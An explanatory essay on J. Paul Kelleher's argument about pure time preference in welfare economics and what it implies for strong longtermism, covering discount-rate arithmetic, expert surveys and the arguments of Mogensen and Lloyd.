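# J. Paul Kelleher on pure time preference, and what follows for longtermism

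## Reasons for discounting the future, and what longtermism claims

Pure time preference means giving well-being less weight the later it comes, regardless of how rich or poor its recipients are. Economists include it in cost-benefit calculations, most famously for climate change, as a yearly rate, δ (delta). Whether δ should be anything other than zero is an ethical question, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) illustrate with a single case in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. You can spare either one person from torture in ten years' time or two people from torture in a hundred years' time, and the choice has no other effects. They think you should clearly save the two. But a δ of 1% per year favors saving the one, who counts for about 0.91, while the two together count for only about 0.74. The two options have equal weight at a δ of roughly 0.8%.

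J. Paul Kelleher, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on climate economics, argues in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* (2017) that the standard philosophical account of pure time preference attributes to economists a methodological commitment they don't have to accept. After weighing three objections to pure time preference, he concludes that it "might still be defensible under certain circumstances". He then presents a final argument that, if sound, would be a decisive objection to the way much of welfare economics uses it. The paper does not discuss longtermism or AI, so anything it implies about them is an inference.

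### The discounted sum and the Ramsey formula

Climate economists often compare policies by comparing whole futures. They describe each future as a path of population and consumption over time, and run it through a function that gives it a score. The most common such function is the discounted utilitarian sum, which Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, writes in this form:

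W = Σ Nₜ × w(cₜ) × 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ

For each period t, you multiply the number of people alive (Nₜ) by the well-being (w) each person gets from consuming cₜ worth of goods and services, and then by the discount factor, 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ, which shrinks as t grows if δ is above zero. The score W is the sum of these products over all periods. This version assumes that everyone alive at a given time consumes the same amount, which Kelleher readily admits is false.

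Kelleher explains δ as a hurdle. If δ is 1% and a policy takes one unit of well-being from people this year, it must give people next year at least 1.01 units to avoid lowering the score. Transferring one unit between two people who are both alive today leaves the score unchanged. Kelleher therefore writes that a positive δ "discriminates against future well-being", but the 2017 paper shows that he doesn't oppose δ outright.

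Real policies have costs and benefits in money, so economists also need a rate for discounting consumption, ρ (rho). It is the yearly return that an investment must beat to improve the score. For the sum above, it follows the Ramsey formula:

ρ = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The usual well-being function is w = c¹⁻ᵑ/(1 − η), or w = ln(c) when η is 1. A person who is twice as rich gets half as much well-being from an extra dollar if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

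Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A philosopher's guide to discounting*, gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5% for δ, 0.5 to 4 for η and 1 to 3% for g. If η = 1, g = 2% and δ is zero, then ρ is 2%, and a dollar of benefit in a hundred years is worth about 14 cents today. Raising δ to 1% raises ρ to 3%, and the same dollar is worth about 5 cents. So economists who set δ to zero still discount future money quite heavily. Frank Ramsey, after whom the formula is named, was one of these economists, and he called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible".

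We cannot avoid the ethical question by reading δ off market interest rates. In a 2024 chapter, Kelleher explains that the interest rate equals δ + ηg only along the top-ranked path, and an economy can easily be on a different path. Even if interest rates did reveal a society's priorities, we could not infer from them what those priorities should be.

### Three reasons to count a future benefit for less

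Pure time preference, measured by δ, means valuing a benefit less purely because it comes later. Someone with this preference would count a sea wall's protection of a town for less if it came in a hundred years rather than today.

They might instead expect the town to be much richer by then, so that each dollar of damage hurts less. This is the ηg term, and it applies only to things that people value less as they get more of them. Greaves and colleagues point out that this is true of money but not of joy or sadness, since agony hurts no less when the sufferer's society has a high GDP. If future people will be poorer than us, g is negative and the term makes their consumption count for more than ours. If δ is also low enough, ρ is negative.

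Or they might suspect that there will be no town. The hazard rate is the yearly chance that humanity, and with it the stream of future benefits, comes to an end. If that chance is h, the probability of lasting t years is (1 − h)ᵗ, which is almost exactly the same as a discount factor with δ = h. This makes it convenient to include the hazard rate in δ, as Nicholas Stern did in his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. Mintz-Woo explains that Stern thought δ should be close to zero, and positive only because humanity might go extinct. Mintz-Woo adds that extinction is one of many outside events that could stop a policy from delivering its benefits, so Stern's reasoning should lead to a higher δ than he used.

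Including extinction risk in δ makes its meaning ambiguous. Someone who reports a δ of 0.1% because of asteroids and pandemics may think that a life in the year 3000 matters as much as a life today, if that person comes to exist. Strictly speaking, someone with this view has no pure time preference.

Small rates matter here because they compound. The table shows how much of its weight a unit of well-being keeps, at 1% and at a rate ten times lower:

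| Years from now | Weight at δ = 1% | Weight at δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

At 1%, it would take about 21,000 units of well-being in a thousand years' time to match one unit today.

### What longtermism claims

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which has become the standard statement of the view, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger claim that our impact on the far future is "the most important feature of our actions today". By "far future" they mean everything after some distant date, such as a hundred years from now.

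Their claim comes in two versions. Axiological strong longtermism is about which options are best. It holds that, in the most important decisions we face today, every option that is near-best overall has two features: it is near-best for the far future, and its benefits are much larger in the far future than in the near future. Deontic strong longtermism is about what we ought to do. It holds that, in those decisions, we ought to choose options with these two features. The decisions they have in mind concern how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is open to them, and which career a person should choose. In both versions, "benefits" means benefits in prospect, given what we know when we decide. Moving from the axiological version to the deontic one requires a further argument.

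The case for the axiological version of longtermism rests mostly on how many people could live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number is 10²⁴, and their most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. On the cautious estimate, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

That multiplication works only if far-off lives count as much as present ones, which is why Greaves and MacAskill call a zero δ "near-essential" to their argument. They say that even a modest positive rate would defeat it. If a population stayed the same size and equally happy forever, then at a 1% rate the next hundred years would hold about 63% of its total discounted well-being, and all later years would hold the other 37%. Greaves and MacAskill defend a zero rate by appealing to a consensus that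 they describe as almost universal among moral philosophers and fairly widespread among economists.

A commenter on MichaelA's 2021 forum post, *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, argues that strong longtermism could survive a positive discount rate δ if it is low enough. The threshold depends on how much more value there is to influence in the future than now, and on how quickly our ability to predict consequences fades. The commenter also suggests that total well-being might grow faster than the discount rate for a very long time, perhaps 10,000 years.

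For growth to offset a 1% discount rate over 10,000 years, total well-being would have to increase by a factor of about 10⁴³. The most extreme scenario in Greaves and MacAskill's paper, with digital minds spread across the Milky Way, has only 10²⁴ times as many lives per century as their Earthbound one. A shorter burst of growth would offset some of the discounting, but a 1% rate would eventually outweigh it.

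The point about low rates holds up much better, and Greaves and MacAskill's own figures allow a rough check. They guess that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending on AI safety would lower the chance of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. Take their Earthbound future, with ten billion lives per century for a million years. Without discounting, each $100 is then worth about 100 lives, against 0.025 lives for $100 of malaria bednets. Now count only lives from year 100 onwards, and discount them:

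- At δ = 1%, the $100 is worth about 0.004 lives, and the bednets win easily.
- At δ = 0.1%, it is worth about 0.09 lives, or nearly four times the bednets.
- At δ = 0.01%, it is worth about one life, or forty times the bednets.

The crossover is near 0.3%. The exact number is not very reliable, because it depends on their guess about what a billion dollars can do. But it does show that positive rates can have very different consequences, and that a δ of 0.01% is a much smaller problem for strong longtermism than a δ of 1%.

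### What economists and philosophers say δ should be

The best evidence on expert opinion comes from Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. They surveyed philosophers who had published on discounting, asking about horizons of more than a hundred years, and compared the answers with those that economists had given to an identical survey. The economists' answers are older: Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quoted the headline figures when they first appeared. The fullest breakdown for δ is in a working-paper version, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues' *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*:

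| | Philosophers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Experts identified | 46 | 627 |
| Replied | 29 | 197 |
| Gave a number for δ | 14 | 180 |
| Median δ | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Mean δ | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Answered exactly zero | 64% | 25% |

Zero is the most common answer in both groups, and the philosophers' answers are significantly lower overall (p = 0.043). A few very high responses raise both means, so the medians are a better guide. But the sample is small, and 64% represents only nine of fourteen people. About half of the philosophers who replied refused to give any numbers, many because they disliked the whole framework, and it is unknown what they would have said about δ. The 2023 article also uses a median of 0.075% for philosophers in its climate-model runs, based on the ten who gave values for both δ and η.

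The philosophers' answers give decent support to the consensus that Greaves and MacAskill appeal to, though with five dissenters out of fourteen, agreement is not "almost universal". The economists' answers give weaker support. Greaves and MacAskill cite the economists' survey as showing 38% agreement with what they call the "Ramsey-Stern view", presumably because that count includes answers close to zero as well as exactly zero. Either way, most of the economists chose a higher rate, and their median of 0.5% is above the rough crossover of 0.3%.

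The economists and philosophers do agree on the overall discount rate for money. The mean recommendation is 2.27% in both groups, and 77% of the economists and all but one of the philosophers find 2% acceptable. This agreement helps longtermists less than it appears to, because the median philosopher's lower δ and higher η roughly cancel out in the climate model, but not when counting lives instead of dollars.

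Some of the reasons respondents gave for a δ above zero are not really about time, either. The most frequent in both groups was the risk that humanity won't be around to benefit. One economist suggested "0.2% or so" for catastrophic risk. One philosopher was also comfortable including extinction risk in the rate, but added that it is morally acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people who are nearer and dearer to us. That is a claim about what we owe to different people, and someone can accept it while believing that a distant stranger's suffering is just as bad as a neighbour's.

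## Kelleher's argument: ranking outcomes and deciding what to do

We can judge a choice by how good the resulting world is, or by whether a particular person ought to make it. Kelleher bases the 2017 paper on this distinction. Philosophers who attack pure time preference tend to assume that economists are applying the first standard. Kelleher replies that economists are free to apply the second.

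### One formula, two rankings

An act can meet one standard and fail the other, as in a famous case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A surgeon has five patients, each of whom will die without a different organ. She kills an innocent visitor and uses the organs to save all five. The surgeon has promoted good, since five people live instead of one, but she has clearly acted wrongly. John Broome, a moral philosopher and former economist, uses the case to separate promoting good from acting justly, and Kelleher quotes the passage at length in *The Social Cost of Carbon from Theory to Trump*.

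The discounted utilitarian sum gives each possible future a score, but the algebra doesn't determine what a higher score means. It could mean that the world is better in that future, from no one's particular standpoint, which makes the scores a ranking by goodness. Or it could mean that we ought to choose that future, all relevant reasons considered, which makes them a ranking for choice. (Kelleher calls this second ranking the "Dasgupta-Koopmans ordering*", after the economists Partha Dasgupta and Tjalling Koopmans.) A ranking for choice can take account of agent-relative reasons, which hold for a particular agent because of who they are or what they have done, such as the surgeon's reason not to kill the visitor.

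With that in place, the core of the argument is short:

1. In a ranking by goodness, δ should be zero.
2. Economists don't have to rank by goodness. They can rank for choice instead.
3. A ranking for choice can include agent-relative reasons, and one of these might be a prerogative: the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people may give their own interests extra weight instead of always doing what is best overall.
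4. A positive δ is one way of building that prerogative into the formula.
5. So a positive δ might be defensible in a ranking for choice.

Kelleher grants the critics their first premise, and an example shows why. Two futures each contain a lucky generation with 10 units of well-being and an unlucky one with 4, living thirty years apart. The futures differ only in which generation comes first. With δ at zero, they tie. With δ at 1% a year, the future where the lucky generation comes first scores about 13.0, and the other scores about 11.4. The second future ranks lower only because its lucky generation is born later, and it's hard to see what could justify that from an impartial standpoint.

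So all the controversy is in the later premises.

### Arrow and the fear of excessive sacrifice

A prerogative for the present generation is meant to address a worry raised by the economist Kenneth Arrow, that without discounting, morality would require people today to give up far too much for their descendants.

A very simple model economy shows the problem. Suppose that income is a fixed percentage, r, of the capital stock, and that population is constant. Along the top-ranked path, r equals δ + ηg, so consumption grows at g = (r − δ)/η. To make the capital stock grow at that rate, people must save a share g/r of their income. If δ is zero, that share is just 1/η. With r at 5%, the savings rates come out like this:

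| | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| δ = 1% | 53% | 40% | 20% |
| δ = 2% | 40% | 30% | 15% |

At the fairly ordinary value of η = 2, a utilitarian who does not discount future wellbeing would have everyone save half their income, forever, for people who will be much richer than they are. Raising δ to 2% lowers the savings rate to 30%.

John Rawls, Simon Caney, and Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit all regard this use of δ as ad hoc. They argue that if utilitarianism makes absurd demands, the fault lies with utilitarianism, and discounting future people's well-being until the demands no longer seem absurd doesn't fix it. If we believe that no generation has to make enormous sacrifices, we should say so directly instead of discounting the value of future lives.

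This objection works well against someone who thinks δ measures how much future lives matter, but Kelleher points out that Arrow need not think so. On Kelleher's reading, Arrow uses δ to express the prerogative itself. Future well-being is just as good as ours on this view, and its lower weight reflects a limit on what it can require of us. The formula and the number stay the same, but δ no longer measures the value of future lives, so the charge of getting that value wrong doesn't apply.

 

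Kelleher's reply answers the critics only in part, though. In the torture case from Greaves and colleagues, neither option requires the chooser to sacrifice anything, so a prerogative against excessive sacrifice doesn't apply. Yet a δ of 1% still favors saving one person over two. The prerogative therefore supports discounting only where present people would have to make sacrifices for the benefit. Whether it supports a weight that shrinks every year is a further question about the shape of Arrow's weighting.

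A ranking can also misrepresent a permission. Scheffler's prerogative allows people to put themselves first, but it also allows them to be generous. A single ranking with a positive δ can place the generous option below the selfish one, which makes generosity look like a mistake.

### Broome's three objections

Broome's first objection involves the novelist Thomas Hardy. Suppose posthumous fame is good for the person who has it, so we can still make Hardy's life go better by promoting his novels. A constant discount rate makes each year's well-being count for more than the next year's, so if we also apply it to the past, the well-being of the dead counts for more than that of the living. Hardy was alive a hundred years ago, so at a δ of 1%, a unit of well-being for him outweighs a unit today by 2.7 to 1, and at 3% by about 19 to 1. We would have to make great sacrifices now for a novelist's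 reputation, which is ridiculous.

On the prerogative reading, people can discount the future without giving extra weight to the past. A prerogative protects the people who are choosing, and it gives them no reason to rank the dead above themselves.

That escape leads to the second objection, that choices can later turn out wrong. Say we can give up one unit of well-being now to provide two units in a hundred years. At a δ of 1%, those two units count for 0.74, so we decline. If people a century from now give us the inflated weight of 2.7, they will agree with our decision. But if they count past people equally with themselves, as the answer to the Hardy case suggests they may, they will rank our choice as the worse one, because we turned down two units to keep one.

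This would be a serious defect in a ranking by goodness, because how good a future is shouldn't depend on when someone asks. It is much less worrying in a ranking for choice. If a parent rescues their own child instead of two strangers, the strangers' families will rank that choice very differently, but few of us would conclude that the parent acted wrongly. This reply is less convincing when the same people make a choice at 20 and regret it at 70.

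The third objection is that we don't need pure time preference to lower the required savings rate, because η can already do that. In the savings table, with δ at zero, raising η from 2 to 4 cuts the rate from 50% to 25%. If the problem is that poor ancestors must sacrifice for rich descendants, we can give more weight to the poor regardless of when they live.

### The volcano

Kelleher answers the third objection with a case in which a volcano or similar natural disaster will leave our descendants worse off than we are unless we pay to prevent it.

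Some invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. The present generation consumes 100. If it does nothing, every later generation will consume 80. Prevention would reduce the present generation to 85 and lift every later one to 85, and all the generations are the same size. With η = 2, well-being is −1/c, so:

- the present generation loses 1/85 − 1/100, or about 0.00176
- each later generation gains 1/80 − 1/85, or about 0.00074

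With δ at zero, prevention breaks even at 2.4 later generations, so it comes out ahead once three generations benefit. The next table shows how the break-even point changes with η. For comparison, the last column assumes the same sacrifice benefits rich descendants, who move from 200 to 205.

| η | Break-even, poorer descendants | Break-even, richer descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 generations | 3.0 generations |
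| 1 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 31.9 |

A higher η weakens the case for sacrifice by the present generation when descendants are richer, as Broome claims, but strengthens it when they are poorer. Once four later generations benefit, no η of zero or more can justify sparing the present generation, and only a positive δ can. If a generation lasts thirty years and η is 2, a δ of about 1.2% a year is enough to rank doing nothing first, even if the benefits of prevention last forever.

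So if it's permissible not to prevent the disaster, δ can capture something that η can't. Kelleher finds it intuitively permissible but doesn't defend the intuition, and his argument depends heavily on it.

The invented numbers give a reason for doubt. After paying for prevention, the present generation has 85, the same as everyone else, so it's a stretch to call the sacrifice excessive. If the present generation instead falls from 100 to 50 and later ones rise only from 80 to 81, the intuition that we may refuse is much stronger. With δ at zero and η = 2, prevention still produces the higher total after 65 generations, but raising η to 3 now moves the break-even point to 79. A higher η fails to protect present people when they stay at least as rich as those they are helping, and those sacrifices look least excessive, so the intuition is weakest in the cleanest version of the case. This doesn't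 refute Kelleher, because 65 and 79 are both finite, and maximizing the undiscounted sum will still require the sacrifice if humanity lasts long enough.

We cause the damage from climate change, unlike the damage from a volcano, so the duty that stops the surgeon from killing the visitor could apply to us. Although an agent-relative prerogative lets present people do less than the best, an agent-relative duty not to inflict harm could therefore require them to do more for the future than a ranking by goodness would suggest.

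### The argument that would settle it

The final argument of Kelleher's 2017 paper has two premises: that welfare economics should rank futures by goodness only, and that δ must be zero in such a ranking. The conclusion is that δ must always be zero in welfare economics, whatever prerogatives people may have.

Kelleher has already granted the second premise, so the argument depends on the first, which he states without endorsing. The first premise has some appeal because economists could report which future is best, and citizens and governments could then decide how much sacrifice to accept. This would make the prerogative explicit rather than hiding it in a parameter. But economists could no longer go straight from the top-ranked future to a policy recommendation, which is what Kelleher says most climate economists want to do.

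### Kelleher's later work

*From Theory to Trump* is largely about the jump from ranking outcomes to deciding what to do. Kelleher calls it "Value→Choice", the claim that a ranking by value reflects everything relevant to choosing a policy, and argues that nothing in economics forces anyone to accept it. The economists David Pearce, Edward Barbier and Anil Markandya, for example, would discount later well-being in line with how people trade off present and future in their own lives. Their δ is therefore positive, but they would use the resulting ranking only to choose among policies that respect the rights of future generations.

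Nicholas Stern's 2006 review has the opposite problem. Stern used a near-zero δ and acknowledged that the framework left out rights and justice, yet concluded from it that strong action was "clearly warranted". Kelleher doesn't reject that conclusion, but thinks the argument is missing a step between a partial ranking and a verdict on policy.

The same gap affects the social cost of carbon, the dollar figure for the harm from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Economists calculate how much an extra ton lowers a future's score, then divide that by how much losing a dollar of consumption today lowers it. Different rankings can produce different figures, so Kelleher warns against talking about "the" social cost of carbon. Only a figure from a ranking that covers every relevant consideration could identify the policy that is "optimal" in the sense that matters for a final decision.

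Official practice in the United States differed greatly from this. The Obama administration's working group defended its highest consumption discount rate, 5%, partly by citing credit card interest rates. Under the first Trump administration, the Environmental Protection Agency used a 7% rate and counted only domestic damage, and the central estimate fell from $51 a ton to $1. Kelleher calls the 7% rate a significant mistake in economics and ethics.

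Kelleher has become more sympathetic to William Nordhaus, the climate economist whose high discount rates philosophers have criticized for decades. In a companion paper, *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis* (2017), Kelleher notes that Nordhaus's rate of roughly 6% makes climate damage a century away count about a hundredth as much as it does at Stern's 1.4%. Even so, Kelleher suggests that some of the disagreement between economists and philosophers is "more apparent than real". In *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus* (2019), he reads Nordhaus as predicting what countries would do about emissions, given their existing priorities, if they could stop free-riding on one another. Kelleher objects that Nordhaus then calls the result "optimal", which makes the prediction sound like a recommendation.

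In the 2024 chapter, Kelleher goes further and suggests that Nordhaus may not be ranking futures at all. General equilibrium theory, which studies how markets behave, judges outcomes by Pareto efficiency, meaning that nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less. Under certain assumptions, every efficient outcome maximizes a function that looks identical to the discounted utilitarian sum. But the parameter in δ's place describes people's preferences, specifically how quickly their concern for their descendants fades from one generation to the next. It does not specify how much anyone's well-being should count.

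If that is what Nordhaus is doing, the philosophers' criticisms "have been misplaced". In 2017 Kelleher argued that one formula could express two kinds of ranking, and by 2024 he thought it might not express a ranking at all. Kelleher still says that Nordhaus never really defends aiming for that particular efficient outcome, which takes the existing distribution of wealth between generations as given. Nor does Nordhaus defend recommending the emissions cuts without the transfers of wealth needed to reach that outcome.

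In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Kelleher (2025) distinguishes four concepts of the social cost of carbon and argues that none of them can capture all the ethical considerations that matter for climate policy. In a short account of the book that the blogger Zeringue (2025) published as *J. Paul Kelleher's "The Social Cost of Carbon"*, Kelleher recommends John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as the proper foundation for evaluative climate economics. Roughly, the theorem shows that if individuals and society both evaluate risky prospects consistently, and society never opposes what is better for everyone, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual well-being. Making the weights equal requires a separate premise about impartiality, so accepting the theorem doesn't by itself commit Kelleher to a δ of zero.

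The book discusses δ mainly in chapter 5, "Normative Abridgement and Pure Time Discounting". In his public summary, Kelleher mentions an argument for δ based on uncertainty and describes the chapter as a much longer treatment of the subject, but he doesn't say whether he still thinks a positive δ might be defensible. "Normative Abridgement" might refer to a ranking that deliberately leaves out some ethical considerations, which would be close to his closing argument in 2017, but this is a guess based only on the title.

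The selected publications on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *J. Paul Kelleher* page include nothing on longtermism or AI. His listed interests are applied ethics, political philosophy and the philosophy of economics, as they bear on health and climate policy.

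## How longtermist philosophers treat favouring the present

Kelleher's 2017 argument does not undermine axiological strong longtermism, which relies on a ranking by goodness, because he grants that δ should be zero in such a ranking. Deontic strong longtermism is more vulnerable to his argument because it concerns what we ought to do, and he allows for agent-relative reasons to favor the present when deciding that. This is an inference from comparing his distinction with Greaves and MacAskill's.

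### From what is best to what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill know that they need an extra argument to get from "best" to "ought", and they appeal to how much is at stake. They say we ought to choose a near-best option when an enormous amount of value depends on the choice, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and "personal prerogatives are comparatively minor". If the near-best options overall are those that are near-best for the far future, we ought to choose one of those.

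The forum post *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this principle "extremely modest", because even moderate opponents of consequentialism let high enough stakes override the most serious prohibitions.

For a single gift, the principle does look modest. Most people think you may keep $4,000 for yourself even if spending it on bednets would save a stranger's life. On the Earthbound figures used earlier, the same $4,000 spent on AI safety would save about 4,000 lives in expectation. A prerogative just strong enough to excuse not buying the bednets would have to be 4,000 times stronger to excuse not funding AI safety.

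But the next $4,000 would do just as much good, and so would the $4,000 after that. The sacrifices add up to the one that worried Arrow, and at some point the cost to the giver stops being comparatively minor. The principle therefore supports a duty to give up something for the far future, but it doesn't specify how much.

A prerogative allows people to favour the present but does not require them to, so someone who gives away half their income to reduce extinction risk does nothing wrong. According to the forum post, a good person can have decisive reasons to do the best thing even if nobody calls it a duty.

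More importantly, many of the choices that interest Greaves and MacAskill involve money that someone has already set aside for doing good. A foundation that moves a grant from malaria to AI safety sacrifices nothing of its own, so a prerogative to protect one's own interests is beside the point. To defend the malaria grant, you would need a reason to favor other people who are alive today. (A government spending its citizens' taxes is a harder case, because the citizens do bear the cost.)

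Andreas Mogensen rejects the stakes principle outright in *Staking our future* (2019), drawing on the non-identity problem. Large-scale choices change who will exist. Most people living in a bad future would never have existed in the better one, so it's hard to say that our choice made them worse off. Mogensen thinks this gives plausible grounds for denying that we ought to pursue the main interventions longtermists discuss just because they would be best.

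Karri Heikkinen argues that the same principle brings longtermism into conflict with moral views on which many small claims cannot together outweigh one large one. A tiny cut in extinction risk does very little for any particular future person, whereas a bednet may save a child's life. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against such views instead of trying to accommodate them.

### A single lower weight, or one that keeps shrinking

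If we do accept some reason to favor the present in a ranking for choice, how much this weakens the case for longtermism depends on how the discount changes over time. Arrow's principle gives every generation after the present one the same reduced weight. Exponential discounting, which the standard formula uses, reduces the weight further every year.

Take a future that lasts a million years, with the same total well-being in each year. The table shows how many years' worth of present well-being it is worth under different weightings:

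| Weight given to later well-being | Years' worth remaining |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 1,000,000 |
| One tenth, for everyone later | 100,000 |
| 1/500, for everyone later | 2,000 |
| δ = 1% a year | about 100 |

A single weight would have to be about one ten-thousandth to reduce the value of future benefits as much as a 1% discount rate does. On the earlier figures for bednets and AI safety, bednets beat AI safety only if the weight is below 1/4,000. So a prerogative of any ordinary size is too weak to defeat longtermism on the numbers, though exponential discounting does defeat it.

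It's also hard to see how a prerogative could justify exponential discounting, because a weight that keeps falling needs a reason that also fades with time. My interest in not being ruined for the sake of future people is the same whether they live in 200 years or 20,000.

### Partiality between generations

Family ties are an obvious possible justification for pure time preference. Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?* (2019) defends pure time preference on this basis. The title quotes Nicholas Stern, who thought this was the only ethical argument for it with any traction. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published the paper, as well as Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism.

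The idea is that the next generation are our children, nieces and nephews, the one after that are our grandchildren, and so on. Common-sense morality lets us favor close relatives more than distant ones. We could therefore care more about our children's generation than about later ones without thinking that later generations have a lower moral status, just as Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that she has a higher one.

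He cites Kelleher twice in setting this up, once to support the claim that economists can keep Ramsey's mathematics without his utilitarianism, and once to support the complaint that philosophers have looked only for agent-neutral reasons to discount, meaning reasons that apply to everyone alike.

Derek Parfit dismissed the family argument in less than a page of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm, so they could not justify discounting every kind of effect. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think you may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but diverting it is much harder to justify if the one is your own child.

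Parfit also pointed out that a constant discount rate eventually makes your own descendants count for less than a stranger alive now. Kinship can't justify that, because it adds extra concern on top of what we owe everybody. As that concern fades, δ has to fall towards zero.

Mogensen accepts this and gives up the constant rate. The drawback is that one generation may make plans that the next has reason to reverse. He doesn't think this is irrational, because the two generations are different people with different families.

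That concession matters a great deal for longtermism because it sets a minimum weight for future lives. At a constant annual discount rate of 1.5%, a unit of well-being in 500 years counts for 1/1,710 of a unit now. To justify that weight by kinship, we would have to value one of us as much as 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen calls "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He finds it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

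With that floor, AI safety still beats bednets by eight to one on the earlier figures. Mogensen doesn't do this calculation, but he concludes that very large future populations could dominate our decisions even so, and that present people may have to make very great sacrifices.

Kinship discounting also gives us no reason to prefer a stranger who is near in time to one further away in time, and it can't produce a single discount rate for everyone because people have different relatives. Mogensen illustrates the first problem with rich countries choosing between cutting emissions, to help future people in poor countries, and funding health and clean water there now. Most citizens of rich countries are unrelated to either group, so their δ should be zero.

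Mogensen's solution is to ask what the whole world community should do. In his example, Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and an unrelated third person are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two people if they work together. Neither mother has any special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children rather than the stranger. Everyone in the next generation is likewise the child of somebody in the present one, so none of them is a stranger to humanity as a whole, and a shared discount rate makes sense from that standpoint. Mogensen suggests that this standpoint suits problems that need international coordination, such as risks from AI.

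There are no living strangers left to compare our descendants with, which seems to remove the limit on clan loyalty as well. It is just luck that we haven't discovered humans on another planet, so Mogensen restores the limit by asking how many of them one of us would outweigh.

The most serious objection is that the world community can't be Kasei's parents, as two people can, so a parent's reasons don't simply transfer to it. Mogensen admits this and leaves the correct account to future work. Without one, the argument has to rest on the reasons individuals have. An individual donor is usually unrelated both to the children who sleep under bednets and to people in the far future, in which case kinship gives the donor no reason to favor either.

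The 1/500 floor is not very secure either. Mogensen also says that common sense permits parents to weight their own child's welfare at "hundreds or thousands times" that of unrelated people in poor countries. If a factor of thousands is acceptable there, a floor of 1/5,000 doesn't seem outrageous, and that would be low enough to make the bednets the better choice.

### The two missiles

*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021), another of the institute's working papers, defends a stronger view called Robust Temporalism. On this view, closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, whether or not the people involved are related. Kelleher's prerogative would permit you to save the smaller, nearer group, whereas Robust Temporalism can require you to.

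Lloyd's main case involves a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town in seventy years, when it will have 6,000 people. She can deactivate only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000.

A 2003 survey by Shane Frederick seems to point the other way. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in a hundred years is as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that this is a judgment about how bad the deaths are and leaves open what we ought to do about them, which is the same distinction Kelleher relies on. When Frederick asked how many lives a program would have to save in a hundred years to match saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324. But he worried that the question leads people to think future lives should count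 for less, and that people may doubt whether the promised rescue would ever happen.

Lloyd's explanation of why closeness in time matters starts from the fact that we can only have duties concerning events we could still influence. For the woman in the bunker and the people of the first town, these are almost all the same events. By the time the second missile fires, seventy years of them will be in the past, and nobody in the second town will be able to influence them. Lloyd suggests that sharing this potential moral burden creates a bond, a bit like friendship or nationality, and that the bond strengthens the duty to save.

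Like kinship, the bond adds to a general duty that we owe to everyone, so the weight on future lives levels off above zero. Lloyd uses this to test longtermism. Preventing extinction from biotechnology might cost as little as $7 for each extra future life, while saving a life from malaria costs about $3,500, so the same money buys 500 future lives or one present life. If the weight levels off noticeably below 1/500, the malaria donation is the better choice. Lloyd thinks it might well fall that low, whereas Mogensen thinks it never should.

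The $7 figure is the most favorable one for longtermism. At the other end of the range Lloyd quotes, saving a future life costs $7,000, and spending on malaria does more good even without discounting. With Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures, the threshold is 1/4,000, and Robust Temporalism requires a much steeper discount.

The bunker case doesn't support a weight nearly that low. To prefer 5,000 people to 6,000, you only need to give the later town a weight below five sixths, which is a rate of about 0.26% a year. The intuition may not even be about time, because seventy years is long enough to evacuate a town, and that is hard to ignore even when the example requires it.

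The idea of shared burdens has problems too. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek point out that people alive today might have owned slaves, and would then have shared a duty to pay reparations. It seems absurd that we owe each other more because we could have done wrong together.

Lloyd's bond is also awkward for the malaria comparison, because it holds only between moral agents and most of the people who die of malaria are children under five. Lloyd could reply that these children will become agents if they live, but would then have to explain why potential agency is enough for the bond to hold.

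Lloyd cites Kelleher only in a footnote, as someone attracted to the view that favouring people closer in time is permissible but who stops short of defending it. Lloyd also describes two other arguments for discounting that predate Kelleher's paper. Avner de-Shalit argued in 1995 that we belong to the same moral community as people near us in time, and Duncan Purves argued in 2016 from the non-identity problem.

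### Who else can help?

SJ Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek defend a pure time preference, although they work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and so have no obvious interest in making extinction matter less. They argue that because causes only run forwards in time, people alive now can get help only from each other, while people in the future can get help from us as well as from their own contemporaries.

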